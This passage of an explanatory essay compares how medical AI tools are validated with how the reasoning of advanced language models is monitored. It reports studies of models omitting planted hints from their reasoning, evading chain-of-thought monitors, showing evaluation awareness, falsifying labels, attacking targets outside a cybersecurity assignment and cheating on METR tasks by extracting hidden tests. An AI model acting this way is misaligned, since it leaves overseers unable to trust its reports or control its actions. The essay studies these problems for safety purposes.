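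Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to base treatment on it, then it was useless for those decisions. If patients fare exactly as the old records predicted, changing their treatment made no difference to them. So good calibration in use, which Kelly's contract requires, can't by itself show that a tool helps.

Reading the model wouldn't reveal this fault, because faster tumour growth does mean lower survival, as any cancer doctor would expect. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge. Its error would also have been visible in use, since asthma patients sent home would have died more often than the model predicted. In the radiotherapy case, the prediction comes true because doctors act on it.

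A randomised trial does reveal the harm. If half the patients get care guided by the model and half get usual care, two-year survival is 35% in the first group and 45% in the second, and about 370 patients per arm are enough to detect the difference. A cheaper precaution is to check, before using a prediction to choose a treatment, which treatment the patients in the records received.

### What happens to doctors' skills

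Doctors who work with software for months may get worse at working without it. In a study that Sánchez reviews, doctors doing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using detection software routinely and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

The study compared two periods without a control group, so the patients or staff may also have changed. Sánchez treats the result as a signal rather than proof. It is still some evidence for a worry that Cinà's group raised without data of their own, and dismissing it would be unwise.

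The loss may not matter much to patients if the software always runs and always works, but it does matter when the software is down or when doctors are supposed to catch its mistakes. A doctor who has stopped looking for flat adenomas is unlikely to catch the ones the software misses, whether or not the software provides explanations.

Loss of skill also distorts later trials. Suppose doctors using the software find adenomas in 35% of patients. That is 6.6 percentage points above the 28.4% rate of doctors who have never used it. It is 12.6 points above the rate of doctors whose unassisted detection has fallen to 22.4% through using the software, but almost half of that apparent gain only makes up for lost skill. To measure the effect properly, researchers could randomly assign some clinics to work without the software on certain days and track unassisted detection in all the clinics.

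### What a good result covers

The MASAI result applies to version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the rates were practically equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

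In MASAI, two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, so a higher share of cancers with that score could be an improvement. The comparison can't confirm this because it used stored images and tested the software alone. Radiologists might look less carefully at a mammogram that a better program has scored 3, and the trial can't show how they would behave with a version it didn't include. Repeating a trial with 100,000 women for every update isn't feasible. A reasonable compromise would be to compare the versions on the same images, as this study did, and then monitor the interval-cancer rate after the change.

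How a clinic uses the software matters as much as which version it uses. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A clinic that let the program clear low-scoring examinations with no human reader would be using it in a way the trial didn't test, even if the software were identical. Where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, the program can't save a second reading, and a comparison with double reading doesn't show whether adding the program would improve on current practice.

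The women in the MASAI trial had a median age of about 54 and all lived in Sweden. It is reasonable to expect similar results from similar women in Norway, but a local check should come before use in a younger population with denser breasts and different scanners. Sensitivity improved across the age and density groups in MASAI, which is reassuring, but only for the range of women it included.

A trial therefore justifies a doctor in relying only on the version tested, for the use tested, in patients like those who took part. London wanted regulators to limit tools in this way. A hospital can justify slightly wider use by argument, and wider use still by testing.

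### How many tools have had such a test

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and only three (0.2%) had been tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

The true numbers are probably higher. The researchers found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, and a trial that a university starts after clearance may never appear there. They linked only three radiology devices to trials, whereas Han and colleagues had counted 11 radiology trials worldwide two years earlier. The two counts cover different things, but the gap suggests that the method missed some trials. Even if it missed nine out of ten trials, about three quarters of the devices would have none.

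Stanford HAI reports that the FDA authorised 258 AI devices in 2025, mostly through routes that don't require new trials, and that 2.4% of the devices with clinical studies had randomised data. RAPS (2025) describes research on 903 devices, of which 505 (55.9%) had a clinical performance study at the time of clearance.

Not every device needs a trial that measures patient outcomes. A good technical test is enough for software that sharpens an image in the background, and radiology, where such software is used, accounts for 78% of the authorised devices. Software that determines who gets a second reading or an antibiotic does need a trial of patient outcomes.

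Existing trials are often too small to detect uncommon harms. Of the 34 that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 25 had 500 or fewer participants. A trial of that size might detect a large average benefit, but it has almost no chance of detecting a harm that affects one patient in a hundred. Only nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup, and 32 had an industry sponsor.

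## What the dispute implies for readable reasoning in advanced AI

The language model in the Kenyan clinics gave its advice in ordinary sentences. Many newer models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems to offer what Rudin wants from medical software, since a person can read how the system reached its result. Developers of the most capable AI systems also hope it will help them notice when a system is about to do harm. Medical researchers have already tested black boxes with readable steps inside them, so their evidence is relevant to that hope.

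### Two kinds of readable step

A legible intermediate is a human-readable step between a model's input and output, and the output should depend on it. Examples are the ten scores between the X-ray and the arthritis grade in the knee model, and the chain of thought between the question and the answer in a language model. A person can read the scores or the chain of thought, but not the computation before and after them.

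| | Concept layer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A fixed list that experts chose | Any words the model produces |
| Correct value for each step | Specialists can label every finding | Usually only the final answer has a known correct value |
| Other routes to the output | None, unless designers add a side channel | The model's internal computation |
| Source of the step's meaning | Training against the experts' labels | Mostly the human writing that the model learned from |

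Concept leakage, such as the ruler raising the asymmetry score, resembles a chain of thought that omits what drove the answer, because in both cases the reader sees a plausible step but not the real cause. However, the ruler affected the diagnosis through the score, whereas in a language model the cause can bypass the text altogether. A chain of thought is therefore closest to a concept model with a side channel. The completeness score that Havasi and colleagues proposed is hard to calculate for a chain of thought, which has no fixed list of findings to compare with the truth.

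*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to produce the output. "Fever and a white patch, so probably pneumonia" is legible. But if the model also relied on the word "portable" in the corner of the X-ray, the sentence lacks coverage, and a doctor could not tell that from reading it.

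Testers can edit a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes, much as a radiologist can overwrite a concept score, but the result is harder to interpret. The last part of a concept model computes the diagnosis from whatever score it receives. A language model may instead change its answer because it defers to the inserted text, as it might to a user's suggestion. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) treats this deference as the main confounder in such tests of medical models that read images and text. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the model's own reasoning produced the original one. The reasoning may also matter when the answer stays the same, since the model may have detected the planted mistake and ignored it.

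### When a model has to write its reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning might still be informative. Its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce text piece by piece and pass each piece through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many consecutive steps of calculation fit into one pass. For a longer calculation, the model has to write intermediate results in the text and read them back, like a person multiplying two long numbers on paper.

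On hard enough tasks, the model has to write out some of its reasoning in a chain of thought. On easier ones it may do so only out of habit, which Korbak and colleagues call a propensity. They trust the habit less because training could remove it. They also concede that the need guarantees little by itself, because the model may still leave out the incriminating part of its reasoning, and some dangerous actions may need hardly any reasoning.

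Developers can also destroy this advantage by accident. Korbak and colleagues think that training at a much larger scale and rewarding only correct final answers might let the text drift away from readable English. Rewarding the reasoning itself, for instance for being short or inoffensive, might make it a worse record of how the model reaches its decisions. A chain of thought may be most informative when nobody trains it to look right, whereas a concept model's scores mean something only because developers train them directly against labels.

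### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A hint test checks whether the reasoning mentions a cause that the testers planted.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The testers ask it again with a hint added, for example that a professor favours option B.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

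Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. The researchers also studied training in which models learned to exploit the hints for reward, and the models disclosed this in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

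Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The jump from 25% to 89.9% is not evidence of progress over time, because the models and judging methods both differed. In other work, Young applied three judging methods to the same 10,276 answers and got rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

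More important for a doctor, the same study found, using a keyword count, that the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time, but their answers did so only about 28.6% of the time. Young thinks the models suppress the admission. A more ordinary explanation is that an answer is a summary and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, a clinician who sees only the answer would usually miss the hint's influence.

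Some researchers doubt that the test measures faithfulness at all. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might prompt a model to reconsider option B and find a sound argument for it, and that argument could then produce the answer. The objection is fair, and reasoning of this kind gives a reader everything she needs to check the argument. But she can't learn from it whether the model would have reached the same conclusion without seeing a professor's opinion in the hint.

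### Medical questions under the same tests

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to list its reasoning in up to five steps and support each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out the quoted text for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

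The other 90% of the reasoning may still have contributed to the answers, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same disease. A sound doctor who sees four typical signs of appendicitis would give the same diagnosis from any three of them. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

They also report that removals improved answers more often than harmed them, which they take as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. This is true of the rates but not the totals. GPT-5 initially got 92 questions right and eight wrong. The published figures imply that removals spoiled roughly 5% of the answers on the 92 and repaired roughly a third on the eight. Removals therefore spoiled more answers than they repaired, and accuracy fell slightly overall, as it did for the other two models. This part of the study is weak evidence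 that the reasoning is unfaithful.

The hint test produced clearer results. When told that a wrong option was correct, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases but still followed wrong hints 80% of the time. So an honest explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and the reader still has to notice the error and object. Ten laypeople rated the three models' replies to real patients' questions about equally, while five physicians saw clear differences.

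Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the questions by reversing a severity, negating a finding, or swapping the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. When one question was edited to ask which drug prevents *chronic* rather than *acute* mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. In 72.9% of cases across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning did not mention the edit and the answer did not change.

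An unchanged answer was usually acceptable, because two clinicians who checked 197 edited questions judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Any fault lies in reasoning that omits the altered fact. Even that isn't always a fault, since a doctor explaining which drug treats a disease needn't mention that the patient is now 70 rather than 40. Rates for individual models ranged from 26% to 96%. Most of the models were small, and the one with the lowest rate answered only 24% of questions correctly, so a low rate doesn't mean a model is good.

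Xu and colleagues also found that corrupting the reasoning left accuracy unchanged and that asking for no reasoning did not reduce it. If these models can answer the questions without a chain of thought, then by Korbak's distinction the written reasoning is optional, and optional reasoning is the kind most likely to play no part in producing the answer. This gives clinicians reason to distrust the reasons a chatbot states on routine questions. It is much weaker evidence about complicated cases in which a model must combine weeks of notes and test results.

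No clinical study has settled the harder cases. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reviews the available tests and calls faithfulness the clearest gap. It found no clinical work that compares what a model computes internally with the reasoning it writes.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

A safety team can use a chain of thought that isn't fully faithful, as long as the text gives misbehaviour away often enough. Researchers call this property monitorability, meaning how well a monitor that reads the reasoning can tell what the model did. The monitor is usually a second AI model. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) scores it by a formula that any radiologist would recognise:

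monitorability score = sensitivity × specificity.

If a monitor catches 80 of 100 bad runs and clears 90 of 100 good ones, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because its specificity is zero. Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.25.

OpenAI used this measure on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease compared with earlier models. OpenAI let the monitor see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought or saw everything, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and outputs.

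Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning. Astra's chains of thought often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, much of the gap closed for the longer ones. This fits Korbak's account, because a model that needs less writing to do a task leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models with no chain of thought, which in the language of concept models means that the side channel has grown.

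The gap did not close in every test. In the "Patient Opinion" set of health questions, a change that OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers even though the reasoning gave what the company calls an "independent-looking rationale". A doctor reading that reasoning would think the model had weighed the evidence for itself. But Astra's final answers in the same test cited the change more often than its predecessor's did. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss those citations, as would a hospital that assumed the hidden reasoning is always more faithful than the final answer.

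OpenAI also reports that Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than earlier models and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. The company says it won't let reasoning become harder to monitor beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model behaves well in new situations. It hasn't published a figure for that limit, and Kelly's contract for hospitals has the same weakness.

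Changes in architecture could reduce monitorability further. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly, so the model does more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the possibility that other companies would follow OpenAI and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

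### What a trial takes for granted

Testing what a system does is the obvious alternative if its readable reasoning is unreliable. This validation-first position deserves the same scrutiny, because clinical trials rely on three assumptions that advanced AI often breaks.

For a validation result to hold, the product has to stay the same. Even the MASAI result didn't automatically carry over to a newer version of Transpara. A language model's name doesn't reliably identify the version someone tested. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it originally launched.

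Validation requires a defined use. Transpara scores mammograms, but a general model may both answer health questions and change a company's software. Small differences in instructions can also change a model's behavior a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and looked for attacks on targets outside the assignment. Astra made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A trial using one set of instructions would accurately measure the attack rate under those instructions, but that rate would be badly misleading if applied to the other set.

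The last assumption is that the thing being tested doesn't respond to the test. Patients in drug trials do respond, which is why trialists use placebos, but the drug doesn't. A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it may be in a test "evaluation awareness", and they usually measure it by counting how often the chain of thought mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

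Later figures are higher, though they come from different tests. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo does not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, given so much evaluation awareness and only three days of testing, although the same result would be impressive in a drug safety trial.

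OpenAI tried to make its tests more lifelike with a method similar to the silent running that hospitals use. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model produce the next turn, and used software to simulate the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model's reasoning showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness is therefore a less likely explanation for the improvement, though a model could have been aware of the test without its reasoning showing it.

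Evaluation awareness therefore makes validation depend partly on readable reasoning, because testers know about it mainly from reading the chain of thought. If models write down less of their reasoning, the measured rate of evaluation awareness may fall while the problem stays the same, and behavioural tests would then look more trustworthy than they are.

### Eleven hours or more than 270

Scoring can also undermine a behavioural test. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it built exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

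| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Research & Development World reports the middle row and METR's conclusion that none of these figures is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. All three estimates come from the same model on the same tasks, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest.

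The pneumonia network that recognised the hospital posed a similar problem, but testing it on X-rays from a new hospital was enough to expose this. METR had to judge for each run whether the model had solved the task or bypassed it. METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought for this evaluation, so its testing could also draw on readable reasoning.

METR did have a rule for cheating before it saw the results, and a strict trialist would report only the 11.3 hours, which shows what the model achieves by legitimate means. Someone worried about what it could do if it ignored the rules would want the other figure. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so even the strict figure depends partly on the test.

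### Necessary, sufficient or one check among several

Some people would extend Rudin's rule and rely on advanced AI only if people can understand how it works. Their best argument is that a model might behave well in every test and then fail severely in a rare situation that nobody thought to test, and that only understanding how it works could rule this out. But no short formula can write software or hold a medical conversation, so this position needs a method for understanding very large networks. The leading candidate is mechanistic interpretability, which Cinà and colleagues describe as dissecting a model to find which parts produce which behaviours. Korbak and colleagues call the progress promising but say that reliable tools for overseeing AI agents will need further breakthroughs. Anyone who thinks such understanding is necessary should therefore accept that the most capable systems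 aren't ready for high-stakes use. That view is coherent, but it means going without the benefits those systems could bring there.

The opposite view is that good behaviour in thorough tests is enough. London's account of the history of medicine supports this view, and so do the hint studies, which show how persuasive yet incomplete a written explanation can be. The view also works well for narrow tools. A program that scores mammograms doesn't behave differently when researchers are watching, and they can count the cancers it misses in a trial.

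Relying on validation alone is harder to defend for general systems that act on their own. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor flagged nothing at the highest severity, the category for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. When an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. For the simulation's 54,218 tasks, that is about one in 18,000. A system that handles a million tasks a day could therefore produce about 55 such events daily and still be consistent with the test result. This calculation holds only if the monitor would catch every case and the model behaves the same way outside the simulation.

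Korbak and colleagues take the middle position and treat chain-of-thought monitoring as one imperfect layer beside others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly treats monitoring as an addition to the main protection, which is the model's own alignment, meaning that its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It also calls for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. The faults in medical models support combining methods, since reading the model revealed the asthma rule and external validation revealed the hospital shortcut.

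Several partial checks work best together when they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a behavioural test and a reasoning monitor each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of dangerous models will pass both. But a model that recognises tests and writes down little of its reasoning may pass both for related reasons. If the monitor misses 80% of the models that the test missed, 16% will pass both, and the second check adds very little. The case for combining checks is therefore strongest when they rely on different evidence, such as actions, internal signals and reasoning. Korbak's group warns that harmless-looking reasoning can create a false sense of safety, and several checks with a common weakness could do the same.

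### Where the clinical analogy breaks down

In the experiments with clinicians, a person read each explanation and sometimes still followed bad advice. In chain-of-thought monitoring, software reads the text of every run and passes suspicious cases to people. Over-reliance by clinicians is weak evidence of how well that software works, though it may help predict how engineers respond to its alerts.

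False alarms may also be less of a problem for AI developers than for hospitals. If 100 runs in 100,000 are bad, the monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones raises 80 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. A hospital would switch off a sepsis alert with that record. An AI developer might keep the monitor because, as Korbak and colleagues note, discarding a suspicious output and having the model produce another can take few resources, whereas a hospital can't replace a patient's blood test result this way.

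In medicine, explanations are usually meant to be shown to the doctor, and printing a readable score on a card doesn't make it less accurate. Korbak and colleagues, however, decline to recommend showing chains of thought to users. Users could report problems, but companies might then come under pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, which could make it useless to a monitor.

Medicine tolerates some learning from harm. A trial can stop early, as the vitamin trial did, and a hospital can withdraw a sepsis model after it has missed cases. These safeguards depend on harm occurring one patient at a time and on somebody being able to count it before it spreads. Those conditions hold for an AI system that drafts clinic letters. They may not hold for one that can copy itself or sabotage the systems meant to monitor it, which are among the risks that Korbak and colleagues have in mind. No ethics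 committee would approve a trial in which those were the outcomes, so testers have to study milder substitutes in simulations and argue that the results apply to the real risks.
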